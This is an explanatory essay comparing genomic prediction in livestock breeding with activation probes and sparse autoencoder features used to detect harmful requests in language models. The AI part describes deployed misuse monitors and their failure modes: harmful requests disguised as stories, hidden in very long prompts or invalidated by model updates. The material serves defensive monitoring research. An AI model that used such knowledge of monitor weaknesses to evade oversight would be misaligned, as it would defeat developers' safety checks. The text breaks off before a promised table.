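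## Whether knowing the causal genes improves the prediction

Breeders adopted genomic selection without finding out which genes their markers were tracking. A typical chip types about 50,000 of the millions of variants in the genome, and Johnsson (2023), in *The big challenge for livestock genomics is to make sequence data pay*, notes that these are unlikely to include the variants that cause differences in a trait. Although Meuwissen and Goddard concluded from simulations in 2010 that predictions from whole-genome sequences, which should include those variants, could "revolutionize genomic selection in livestock", the improvement has been small so far, largely because the chips already picked up much of the same information.

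### Markers as a record of relatedness

In the original proposal, a marker helps to predict a trait because it is close to a causal variant and in linkage disequilibrium with it. Habier, Fernando and Dekkers showed in a 2007 simulation (*The Impact of Genetic Relationship and Linkage Disequilibrium on Genomic Selection*) that markers also help by capturing how closely animals are related. Even markers in equilibrium with every QTL gave the predictions some accuracy through relatedness alone.

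Suppose a bull with excellent genes for milk has many daughters in the reference population. They carry pieces of all his chromosomes, so the marker versions typical of him will be more common among high-yielding cows, even on chromosomes with no genes for milk. The method gives those versions small positive effects, and his next calf gets a higher prediction because it carries many of them. The prediction has some accuracy because it reflects who the calf's father is, but markers on chromosomes without milk genes cannot show which of his milk genes the calf received.

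*Genomic BLUP Decoded* (Habier, Fernando and Garrick, 2013) isolated this effect by simulating cattle whose causal variants were all on different chromosomes from the markers. The reference population had 1,001 animals, including seven half-siblings of each animal to be predicted. Prediction from nearly 48,000 markers had an accuracy of 0.22, whereas the pedigree would have given about 0.35. The markers did worse because they also pick up slight chance resemblances to the other 994 animals, whose records then add noise.

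When the markers and causal variants were on the same chromosomes and in linkage disequilibrium, accuracy rose to 0.56 for animals with half-siblings in the reference population and 0.47 for animals without. Most of the accuracy in this example therefore came from linkage disequilibrium. The balance depends on the amount of data, since half-siblings added 0.21 to the accuracy when the reference population contained 98 animals but 0.05 when it contained 1,995. In simulated maize, where each plant had 30 close relatives with records, relatedness alone gave an accuracy of 0.56 and linkage disequilibrium added little.

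Real animals show the same dependence on relatives. *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values* describes a test on 3,863 German Holstein bulls. Habier and his co-workers predicted bulls' breeding values from reference sets of about 2,100 other bulls, and varied how closely the two groups were related. With half-siblings in the reference set, the accuracies for four traits ranged from 0.58 to 0.68, and all four fell when the team left out the closest relatives. *Accuracy of Estimation of Genomic Breeding Values in Pigs* reports an average accuracy of 0.63 for animals with one close relative in the reference population and 0.73 for animals with four.

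Equal shrinkage predicts most real traits about as well as methods that allow some large effects, but this may not mean that these traits depend on very many genes of small effect. Dekkers points out that geneticists usually test their methods on the offspring of animals in the reference population, and that such predictions rely heavily on family relationships. Two methods can therefore score alike even if one tracks the genes much better.

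The German team found just that. They measured how far the accuracy of genomic prediction fell as relatives became more distant, and extrapolated to animals for which a pedigree would be useless. What remained was the accuracy due to linkage disequilibrium:

| Trait | BayesB (allows large effects) | GBLUP (equal shrinkage) |
|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Fat yield | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Protein yield | 0.29 | 0.17 |
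| Somatic cell score | 0.33 | 0.29 |

In the ordinary test with close relatives, the two methods differed noticeably only for milk yield. The figures in the table are less certain than those from the ordinary test, because they come from fitting a line through four levels of relatedness, with only 176 bulls to predict at the most distant level. They also depend on the size of the reference set. With half as many bulls in that set, BayesB's figure for milk yield was 0.24, and its advantage for fat yield and somatic cell score disappeared.

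### The effective number of segments

The earlier formula for accuracy treats the genome as s separate segments that parents pass on whole. Geneticists usually call s the effective number of segments and write it as Me.

*Empirical and deterministic accuracies of across-population genomic prediction* derives the formula from a single segment. If all segments matter equally, each contributes a variance of Vₐ/Me, where Vₐ is the total genetic variance. Estimating the segment's effect from N records leaves an error variance of about Vₚ/N. Here Vₚ is the total variance of the trait, nearly all of which comes from other segments and the environment. The reliability of the estimate is the genetic part divided by the sum of the two:

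reliability = (Vₐ/Me) ÷ (Vₐ/Me + Vₚ/N)

Heritability, h², is Vₐ/Vₚ. Multiplying the top and bottom by N × Me/Vₚ and taking the square root gives

accuracy = √[Nh² ÷ (Nh² + Me)]

Every segment has the same accuracy under these assumptions, so this is also the accuracy of their sum. Suppose a breeder has 4,000 progeny-tested bulls whose daughter averages have a reliability of 0.8, which takes the place of heritability. If Me is 1,000, the accuracy is √(3,200 ÷ 4,200), or about 0.87. For a species with the same chromosomes but an effective population size of 10,000, the formula for the variance of relationships gives an Me of about 61,000. The same 4,000 records would give an accuracy of only 0.22.

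A similar formula shows how little extra markers can contribute. *Estimation of genomic prediction accuracy from reference populations* gives the share of genetic variance that M markers capture as M ÷ (M + Me). When Me is 1,000 segments, 10,000 markers capture 91 per cent and 50,000 capture 98 per cent. *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions* gives the final accuracy as the accuracy of the estimated effects multiplied by the square root of this share. Going from 50,000 markers to every variant in the genome would therefore raise the accuracy in the example from 0.86 to 0.87. Doubling the number of bulls would raise it to about 0.93.

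The benefit of denser markers also levels off in simulations. In *Accuracy of breeding values of 'unrelated' individuals predicted by dense SNP genotyping*, accuracy improved steadily as markers became denser, but the last doubling hardly helped. In Holsteins, that doubling would be equivalent to going from about 30,000 to 60,000 markers.

The accuracy formula gives only a rough forecast for a particular herd or trait. Nobody can count the segments directly, and the published approximations for Me disagree. One approximation is 2NₑLc, in the symbols of the earlier formula for the variance of relationships, and another divides this by ln(4NₑL). For Holsteins, these give 6,000 and 1,000, which would make the predicted accuracy in the example 0.59 and 0.87 respectively.

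*Predictive performance of genomic selection methods for carcass traits* tests both approximations in Korean Hanwoo beef cattle and finds that the observed accuracies fell between the two forecasts. For Japanese Black cattle, *Exploring the size of reference population for expected accuracy of genomic prediction* works backwards from prediction accuracies to an Me of 1,900 to 3,900. Even with those values, the formula overestimated accuracy for reference populations of fewer than 5,000 animals.

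The North American Holstein test suggests a similar range for Me. Predictions based on its 3,576 reference bulls had an average reliability of 50 per cent. If the bulls' own records had an average reliability of 80 per cent, Me would be about 2,900, or higher after allowing for how much pedigree information improved the predictions.

Habier and colleagues object that such formulas also ignore differences between traits. Fat and protein yield have almost the same heritability in German Holsteins, so the formula gives them the same accuracy. But with GBLUP, linkage disequilibrium contributed an accuracy of 0.38 for fat yield and 0.17 for protein yield.

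### Adding the full sequence

Sequencing every animal would cost too much, so geneticists sequence some and use the results to fill in the missing variants of animals typed with a chip, a step called imputation. This gives them millions of variants per animal instead of 50,000. Johnsson lists five studies that used all of these variants in the prediction at once and found little or no benefit. In one of them, Raymond and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes fell. They called this a dilution effect, because the many variants that don't affect the trait made it harder to estimate the effects of the few that do.

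Geneticists had more success when they used the sequence to pick the variants most strongly associated with a trait and added only those to the chip. In 2017, VanRaden and colleagues did this for US dairy cattle and improved reliability by an average of 2.7 percentage points. If reliability starts at 50 per cent, this raises accuracy from 0.707 to 0.726, so selection becomes about 3 per cent more effective. In pigs, the gain in accuracy averaged 2.5 points but varied between lines and traits. Veerkamp and colleagues found no benefit from preselected variants, nor did Calus and colleagues when they analysed the same data with a more sophisticated method.

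An Australian sheep study by Moghaddar and colleagues found the largest gains in accuracy, averaging 8 to 10 points. The formulas predict a larger gain in a population with more segments, because a chip misses more of the genetic variance there. A chip with 50,000 markers would capture 98 per cent of the variance with 1,000 segments, but 83 per cent with 10,000. This may partly explain the sheep result, but the gains in other species were much smaller.

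Even a small gain can be worthwhile if someone has already paid for the sequencing. VanRaden and colleagues compared the value of their 2.7-point gain with the cost of sequencing the bulls that the United States had contributed to an international project, and calculated a high return. Johnsson notes that they did not count the cost of typing 17,000 more positions in every animal. He thinks the case is much less clear for a breeding programme that would have to start sequencing from nothing.

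Simulations produce much the same results, even though the geneticist knows every genotype and every causal variant in them. Real data are less complete, because imputation makes errors and cannot recover every point where chromosomes have exchanged segments. MacLeod and colleagues simulated a population with a history like that of cattle, whose numbers shrank with domestication and again when breeds formed. The sequence included all the causal variants, yet it predicted hardly better than a chip. The optimistic simulation of 2010 had assumed a population with less linkage disequilibrium, and Meuwissen and Goddard had warned that sequence data would help less in a more realistic one.

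Fragomeni and colleagues went further and added every true causal variant to a simulated chip, but accuracy rose only modestly. It rose a lot when they also gave the model the true size of each variant's effect, so that it could weight the variants correctly. They could not estimate those effects accurately enough from the simulated records. Jang and colleagues later ran a similar simulation and found little benefit from including correctly identified variants. Weighting the variants did not help either, so it remains unclear how much good weights could achieve in practice.

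### Why a causal variant adds little to its neighbours

If Holsteins have about 1,000 segments, each averages 3 centimorgans in length and contains about 24 genes. A chip with 50,000 markers has about 50 per segment. One large cattle data set contains 43 million single-letter variants, or about 43,000 per segment. Nearly all of the additional variants are redundant, because the first 50 already identify which version of the segment an animal carries.

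Suppose a variant C adds 20 kg of milk per copy and its neighbour D does nothing, but every chromosome in the reference population carries either both or neither. The records then reveal only that the pair adds 20 kg. The table shows three ways to divide the effect and what each one predicts for a calf with one copy of C, D or both:

| Effects of C and D (kg) | Calf with both | Calf with C only | Calf with D only |
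|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 (the truth) | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| 0 and 20 | +20 | 0 | +20 |

Ignoring its overall shrinkage, ridge regression would split the effect equally between the two variants. Both estimates would be wrong, but they would still give the right prediction for every calf that inherited the pair intact. Knowing that C is the cause improves the prediction only for a calf in which recombination has separated the two variants.

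Such calves are rare. Fifty thousand evenly spaced markers are about 60,000 DNA letters apart, so a causal variant is at most 30,000 letters from the nearest one. A million letters correspond to roughly one centimorgan, so at that distance an exchange separates the two in only about three of every 10,000 transmissions. The example assumes for simplicity that C and D always occur together. In the German Holsteins, neighbouring markers had an average r² of only 0.22, so a single marker is often a poor substitute for the causal variant. Several markers together usually do better, as the French found with their haplotypes.

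The records also cannot separate two causal variants on the same segment. If one adds 20 kg and the other subtracts 15 kg, the method will estimate the segment's effect as 5 kg. That figure is right as long as the two variants stay together. Johnsson calls estimated marker effects "ephemeral" because they describe the current contents of a segment and will change when exchanges break it up.

Treating the segments as independent is a simplification. Pocrnic and colleagues prefer to think of clusters of segments that tend to occur in the same animals. In simulations, they broke the table of genomic relationships down into patterns of similarity and discarded the weakest. Predictions from the remaining patterns were practically as accurate as those from the full table. On this account too, a small population contains a limited amount of genetic information, and Johnsson thinks breeders reached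 that limit sooner than geneticists had expected.

The historians Lowe and Bruce argue in their 2019 paper *Genetics without genes?* that breeders benefited from not having to know what a marker does. In a passage that TRANSGENE quotes, they call markers "ontologically inert", meaning that nobody needs to assume that any one marker has an important structure or function. Physically different kinds of marker could therefore serve the same purpose. Molecular geneticists could supply ever denser maps for quantitative geneticists to use directly in their equations, although the two groups had very different ideas of what a gene was.

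Lowe and Bruce base their account mainly on pigs, but it also fits dairy cattle well. When the first commercial cattle chip came out, a method that required proof of each causal variant could have used only two dairy QTL.

Lowe and Bruce also call markers "relational", because a marker is useful only through its associations with other markers and with traits. A marker's value to breeders changes when those associations change.

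### Other breeds and later generations

In another breed, C and D may not occur together. The three sets of effects in the table then give different predictions, and only the true set is right for every calf. Geneticists therefore hoped that sequence data would help most in predicting across breeds.

Gains in prediction across breeds and lines have also been small so far. Raymond and colleagues, and later Meuwissen and colleagues, used data from a large breed to improve predictions in a small one. Both groups gave more weight to strongly associated variants and found that sequence data increased accuracy slightly. In pigs, Ros-Freixedes and colleagues found that sequence data helped more when they combined several lines than when they analysed each line separately, but the combined predictions were still consistently worse than those from a single line. In France, even a chip with 777,000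 positions had not made one dairy breed's records useful for another.

Accuracy also falls over generations within a breed, and the part due to relatedness falls first. A calf's grandchildren share less DNA with the reference population than the calf did, and exchanges between paired chromosomes keep shortening the pieces they do share. In the maize simulation, Habier and colleagues predicted differences within families, first in the reference plants' own generation and then in the next. Accuracy fell by 0.11, but the part due to linkage disequilibrium stayed the same.

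The German team worried in 2010 that faster breeding would make this worse. A bull's sons can become fathers at about a year and a half, and his grandsons are candidates for selection about two and a half years later. A progeny test takes about four years, so the grandsons' closest relatives would not have results by then. The team expected breeders to reject the less accurate predictions and keep generations long. Breeders switched to young bulls anyway, and have since had to keep adding recent animals to their reference populations.

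Because of this, methods that find the right region of the genome have an advantage that ordinary tests understate. For milk yield in the German bulls, BayesB's accuracy from linkage disequilibrium was nearly twice that of GBLUP, and this part of the accuracy should last. For fat percentage, DGAT1 makes the advantage of such methods visible even in ordinary tests.

### Evidence about what variants do

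Nearly all the cows in the breed have both C and D or neither, so more milk records from that breed will hardly distinguish the two, but a laboratory experiment can. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers make thousands of short pieces of DNA that each carry one version of a variant or the other, put them into cells and measure how strongly each piece switches on a test gene. The result does not depend on which variants cows inherit together. Geneticists can also look for variants in stretches of DNA that are active in a relevant tissue, such as the udder.

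In a simulation by Pérez-Enciso and colleagues, neither using sequence data alone nor selecting variants by their association with the trait improved predictions much. Giving extra weight to variants in genes known to contain causal variants could improve predictions more, provided that the list of genes was accurate enough.

Real evidence of this kind is promising but incomplete. Xiang and colleagues scored genetic variants in cattle by combining their associations with traits, how well evolution has preserved each position, and laboratory data on gene activity. They used the scores to design a chip that improved predictions. They later found that 850,000 variants associated with gene activity could account for 70 per cent of the genetic variance in several traits, more than a random set of the same size could. Johnsson points out that nobody had yet shown how much accuracy this would add.

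Variants can explain a fair amount of genetic variance without improving predictions. Chen and colleagues studied structural variants, which are longer stretches of DNA that some animals lack, carry twice or have in a different place. These explained up to 8 per cent of the genetic variance in milk, fertility and body traits in dairy cattle, but adding them did not noticeably increase the accuracy of predictions. The markers on the chip probably already tracked most of the variants' effects.

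Researchers still know few of the causal variants for such traits. *The future of systems genetics in farm animal sciences* (Devailly and Demars, 2025) names the difficulty of identifying them as a main reason why methods for linking genomes to traits remain limited in farm animals. Laboratory results also don't show how much a variant matters to a farmer. An assay may show that one version of a variant doubles a gene's activity in udder cells, but not how many kilograms of milk this adds.

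Even a known causal variant can have different effects in different populations. Legarra and colleagues worked out how average effects change when genes influence one another. Suppose C adds 20 kg only in cows that also carry a particular version of another gene. It then adds an average of 18 kg in a breed where 90 per cent of cows carry that version, but only 2 kg where 10 per cent do. Differences in feeding and management can also change a variant's effect. The DGAT1 variant's estimated effect on milk yield was about twice as large in the Dutch data as in the New Zealand data.

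## Detecting a trait in a language model from a few features or from all activations

Breeders predict milk yield from markers all over the genome without knowing which variants cause the differences. Developers of language models have a similar problem when they want to detect, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack or a false answer. They can look for signs of either in the numbers a model computes while it processes the text.

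A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) read 5,120 activations per token from a single layer of Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI.

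### Dense probes and sparse features

A dense probe is a simple classifier that uses all the activations at a layer:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. A standard function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, often with the same penalty on large weights as in ridge regression.

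A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without any labels, to rebuild the activations from a few components at a time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as h, and each a measures how strongly that direction is active in the current text. Researchers call these components features. There are far more features than activations, but training keeps nearly all features at zero for any one token. Tillman and Mossing trained an autoencoder at OpenAI with about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active per token (*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, 2025). Researchers interpret a feature by describing what the texts that activate it most have in common, such as mentions of living rooms.

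A small example shows how the two methods are related. Suppose the activations are (2, −1, 3), the probe's weights are (0.5, 1, 0.2) and b is −0.3. The score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, or a probability of 57 per cent. Now suppose an autoencoder splits the same activations into feature 1, with direction (1, 0, 1) and strength 2, and feature 2, with direction (0, −1, 1) and strength 1. Applying the probe's weights to each direction gives feature 1 a weight of 0.7 and feature 2 a weight of −0.8. The score is 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.3, as before. A researcher who kept only feature 1 would get a score of 1.1, or a probability of 75 per cent.

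The same holds for any dense probe:

w·h + b = a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + b

where e is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A probe on every feature is therefore also a predictor that uses the whole representation. The two methods differ in how many features the researcher uses and in how much of the relevant information is in e.

The autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack. Researchers still had reason to think that a few features might predict better, because a probe with fewer weights needs fewer labelled examples and is less likely to fit accidental patterns in them.

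### How far the comparison with breeding goes

The parts of the two problems correspond roughly as follows:

| Livestock breeding | Language models |
|---|---|
| An animal's genotypes at all markers | The activations at a layer |
| Performance record | Label, such as "harmful" or "harmless" |
| Reference population | Labelled examples used for training |
| Estimated marker effects | Weights of a dense probe |
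| Predicted breeding value | Score |
| Mapped QTL | Named features chosen for the task |

A cow has one genome for life, so breeders can genotype her once and use the result with every record she produces. A language model, by contrast, computes new activations for every token of every text, so a probe has to combine information from many tokens or use only one.

Labels are also harder to get than milk records. Farmers can weigh milk, but someone labeling deception must decide whether a model's false answer was deceptive or a mistake. Whether a request is harmful depends partly on who writes the rules. Genuine cases may be rare. If the labels contain consistent errors, a probe can learn those too.

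Geneticists find QTL by comparing genotypes with trait records, whereas an autoencoder learns its features before anyone has chosen a trait to detect. Researchers then use labeled examples to search for features whose activations differ between positive and negative cases. That search is the step most like QTL mapping, and it has similar weaknesses.

### Comparisons on familiar data

The broadest comparison is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, at the last token of each text. For the sparse probes, they ranked features by how much their average strength differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a classifier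 to them.

The team tested whether sparse features would help a researcher who already had good methods. For each task, they took five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured its performance on separate test data. They then repeated the process with sparse probes added to the options. Where the validation data would have been misleading, they compared one sparse probe directly with an ordinary dense probe.

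| Condition | What the team varied | Effect of using sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 per cent of labels flipped at random | No average improvement |
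| New kinds of text | Eight tasks with altered test data | Often worse |

With ample data, the researcher would have picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. In the harder conditions, sparse probes scored best on validation for up to 40 tasks, but choosing them did not improve test results on average. The second and third rows are the most informative, because a few meaningful features should help most when labels are scarce.

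Researchers at Anthropic earlier reported a small advantage for sparse features in detecting biology-related misuse. They used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text instead of its strength at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks. Sparse probes outperformed the dense methods on only 2.2 per cent of tasks when both used the last token, but on 19.6 per cent with max-pooling.

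But the max-pooled probes could use the whole text, while the methods they were compared with used only one token. The team therefore added a dense probe that also uses every token and learns how much weight to give each one, a method called attention pooling. The share of tasks on which sparse features did better then fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from being compared with a weaker method.

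The same question applies to the best result for sparse features. Tillman and Mossing compared methods for detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews, using activations from a version of GPT-4o. Max-pooled sparse probes generally did better than dense probes on the last token. The exception was film reviews with few training examples, probably because the last token already contained most of the relevant information and the other tokens added noise.

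They also tried max-pooling the raw activations, which made the dense probes worse. This makes sense because a high value often means something for a feature but has no particular meaning for a single activation. They did not report a dense probe with attention pooling, so the sparse probes' advantage may again come partly from reading more of the text. A dense probe could match the sparse ones if the researchers added a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and read the activations at the end. This needed fewer labelled examples but more computing, because the model had to process the text again.

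Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and tried to explain why their conclusions differ. They agree that the choice of competing method matters, but note that both favourable and unfavourable studies have used pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain the disagreement. To find the remaining causes, researchers would need to use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier in each comparison.

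One feature was considerably more accurate than a dense probe on the mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset, though the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that this feature, which detects ungrammatical text, often disagreed with the labels and was usually right when it did. They asked three other language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as correct. By that standard, a quarter of the original labels were wrong.

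This is likely because the autoencoder never saw the labels, so it could not learn their mistakes. Sparse features had shown no such advantage, on average, when labels were flipped at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a human labeller's errors can follow a pattern that a dense probe learns. If so, a single feature would be most useful for properties whose labels contain systematic errors. But researchers must first find that feature, and they normally use the labels to do so.

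### Comparisons on new kinds of data

A monitor will be used on texts unlike those in its training set, just as breeders must predict the traits of calves several generations removed from the reference population. Many researchers expected sparse features to outperform dense probes on such texts. A feature that represents the right concept should activate when that concept appears in unfamiliar texts, while a dense probe may depend on incidental properties of its training examples.

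Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature responded to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify a language.

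The team also tested whether sparse probes were failing because they included irrelevant features. They asked another language model to rank eight features by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC on new data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the loss from moving to new data, so the probes failed mostly because even the relevant features did not carry over.

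In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing the idea on a problem that matters more to developers, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of disguise that were not in the training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

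The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new data. No single feature fitted the training examples well. Using five or more features closed most of the gap with the dense probe, and about 20 fitted the training data and did nearly as well on further examples of the same kind. But on the new sources they were clearly worse than the dense probe, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of that second gap.

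The team had used sparse features to clean the data before this comparison. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at telling the two classes apart, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such clues also helped the dense probe, so its near-perfect score partly reflects data cleaning that the sparse features had made easier.

Dense probes do not always transfer well either. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes to recognise whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On the original data, the best single features were right about 80 per cent of the time and the dense probe about 90 per cent. Results on other data varied. A few features matched the dense probe on another set of reading questions, and several features and the dense probe did well on equations with known or unknown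 variables. Some features could recognise whether a question about a person's age concerned a celebrity, but the dense probe did badly on this task.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched again using the new datasets, they found good features for several of them, but not the ones they had selected using the original data. Similarly, a breeder who mapped QTL in one family could miss those that vary in another. The team also found that dense probes trained on different samples closely resembled one another, while the best features resembled one another very little. However, the direction the dense probes shared did not always work well on new data.

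Tillman and Mossing's evidence is mixed in the same way. For both harassment and violence, they trained probes on English texts and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. For a given score on familiar data, sparse probes did worse on new data than ordinary dense probes in two of the four cases. Probes that read the activations after an added question did at least as well as ordinary dense probes in all four.

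Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind report that such results don't count against autoencoders in particular. Even a perfect autoencoder, he said, might not make probes on a few features generalise much better than dense probes. He thought the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a small set of sensible concepts. A researcher from the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a gap this large suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

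Both explanations may be partly correct. Harmful intent may depend on too many concepts for 20 features to cover, just as shell strength in hens depends on hundreds of stretches of the genome. The autoencoder may also have lost some of the information, and researchers can measure that loss directly.

### What the autoencoder loses

Smith and colleagues did this by training a dense probe on the rebuilt activations. Because this probe uses all the features, any loss of performance comes from e, the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data. On new data, it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and by 0.039 with the autoencoder trained further on conversations.

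A researcher who tested only on familiar data would have thought a loss of 0.002 negligible. The larger loss on new data suggests that the missing part included some of the information that distinguishes harmful requests in unfamiliar forms.

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variance in the activations it explains, but this measure can hide large losses in some directions. In many models, a few activations take extremely large values at certain tokens, and most of the variance then lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on ten models and measured that direction separately. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the autoencoder explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. Those other directions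 account for only about 0.11 per cent of the total, so losing a third of that variance hardly changes the overall figure, even though a probe may depend entirely on those directions.

The large direction also makes features unstable. An autoencoder can rebuild it from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. In five of the models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Researchers who choose features by importance may therefore get mostly features that are specific to one training run. QTL that appeared in only one small study were also doubtful, but geneticists could at least check the same position on the chromosome again.

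Delisle and Tan partly fixed the problem by removing the large direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run rose from between 4 and 39.5 per cent to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. The unexplained part of the other directions fell by a third in Qwen but by less than 5 per cent in the other models tested. Even with the correction, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features had a match.

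This problem probably does not explain the poor results of the detection studies, because the main tests by Kantamneni, Heindrich and Smith all used Gemma 2. Of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, the two Gemma models had the weakest large directions, and 87 and 92 per cent of their top 50 features recurred. Delisle and Tan also used much smaller autoencoders than most of the detection studies did.

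### Probes in deployed monitoring

In 2026 several companies described probes that they run, or have built to run, on live traffic. Probes are attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Having a second language model read every conversation can cost nearly as much as running the first.

Anthropic uses probes to help stop people from obtaining instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separately trained language model. False alarms at the first stage matter little, because they only lead to a closer look. In a trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier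 system. It also used less than a fortieth of the computing needed by a version in which one language model checked every exchange. The probe picked up information that the language model missed, so the two together were more robust than either alone.

Google's experience shows how a dense probe can fail outside its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of which was ordinary computer code. The table compares three of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the text:

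| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-pooled probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averaged its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful token scores +5 and an ordinary one −1. A prompt with 500 of each averages +2, but a prompt with 500 harmful tokens among 900,000 averages −0.997. Using the highest single token score instead can cause false positives. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts. The team's preferred probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

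The activations therefore already contained the information, but the probe had combined it badly. Training an attention-pooled probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither remedy solved the problem of disguised attacks. When another language model rewrote the attacks as stories, the preferred probe missed 42 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and a language model for the remaining 8 per cent or so of prompts, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

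Reflection AI's probe is the most recent of the three. It learns from labelled data how to compress the 5,120 activations into 64 numbers, and it carries a summary of the conversation forward from token to token. Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which an AI agent carries out tasks. They set its threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe then detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in the test set. Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, detected 72.7 per cent with a threshold set in the same way.

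Part of that lead comes from the probe flagging passages more readily. It flagged 10.8 per cent of harmless passages, while Kimi K3 flagged 7.2 per cent. The probe still led at equal rates of false alarms. But it had been trained on the same kind of labels used in the test, which a language model had supplied after a long series of questions about each passage. Kimi K3 had only written instructions and a single attempt. On single requests from another source, where the probe's advantage from training was smaller, all three language models compared did better than the probe at low rates of false alarms.

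The probes were still improving at a million labelled passages, much as genomic predictions for Holsteins kept improving with more reference bulls. Alfano and colleagues also trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation instead of one per passage. These were slightly better at recognising conversations that contained harm but much worse at locating the harm.

Alfano and colleagues also compare the designs of seven probes, including ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All seven read the activations directly or through a small network trained for the purpose, and none uses sparse autoencoder features. The developers' choices are weak evidence that sparse features would do worse, because neither Google's nor Reflection AI's main comparison included them.

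The computation required would not rule out monitors that use a few features. Computing all 512,000 features of OpenAI's autoencoder would take 512,000 times as many multiplications as a linear probe, but a monitor that uses ten features can compute just those ten.

Any of these probes may need replacing when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model represents text, and that earlier studies had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. Autoencoder features have the same limitation because they are also directions in one version's activations. Breeders handle a similar problem by adding recent animals to the reference population. Developers could likewise retrain a probe on the new version if they have kept the labelled texts.

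### How many features a trait needs

Fewer than ten markers were nearly enough to predict coat colour in cattle, while predicting overall type took 2,000. Researchers can use the same approach to measure how widely a property is spread over a language model's features. They rank the features, fit probes to the best one, the best ten, the best hundred and so on, and compare each with a dense probe. If performance levels off early, a few features contain most of the usable information.

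The properties studied so far differ about as much as cattle traits do. Kantamneni and colleagues give results for single features on a range of tasks:

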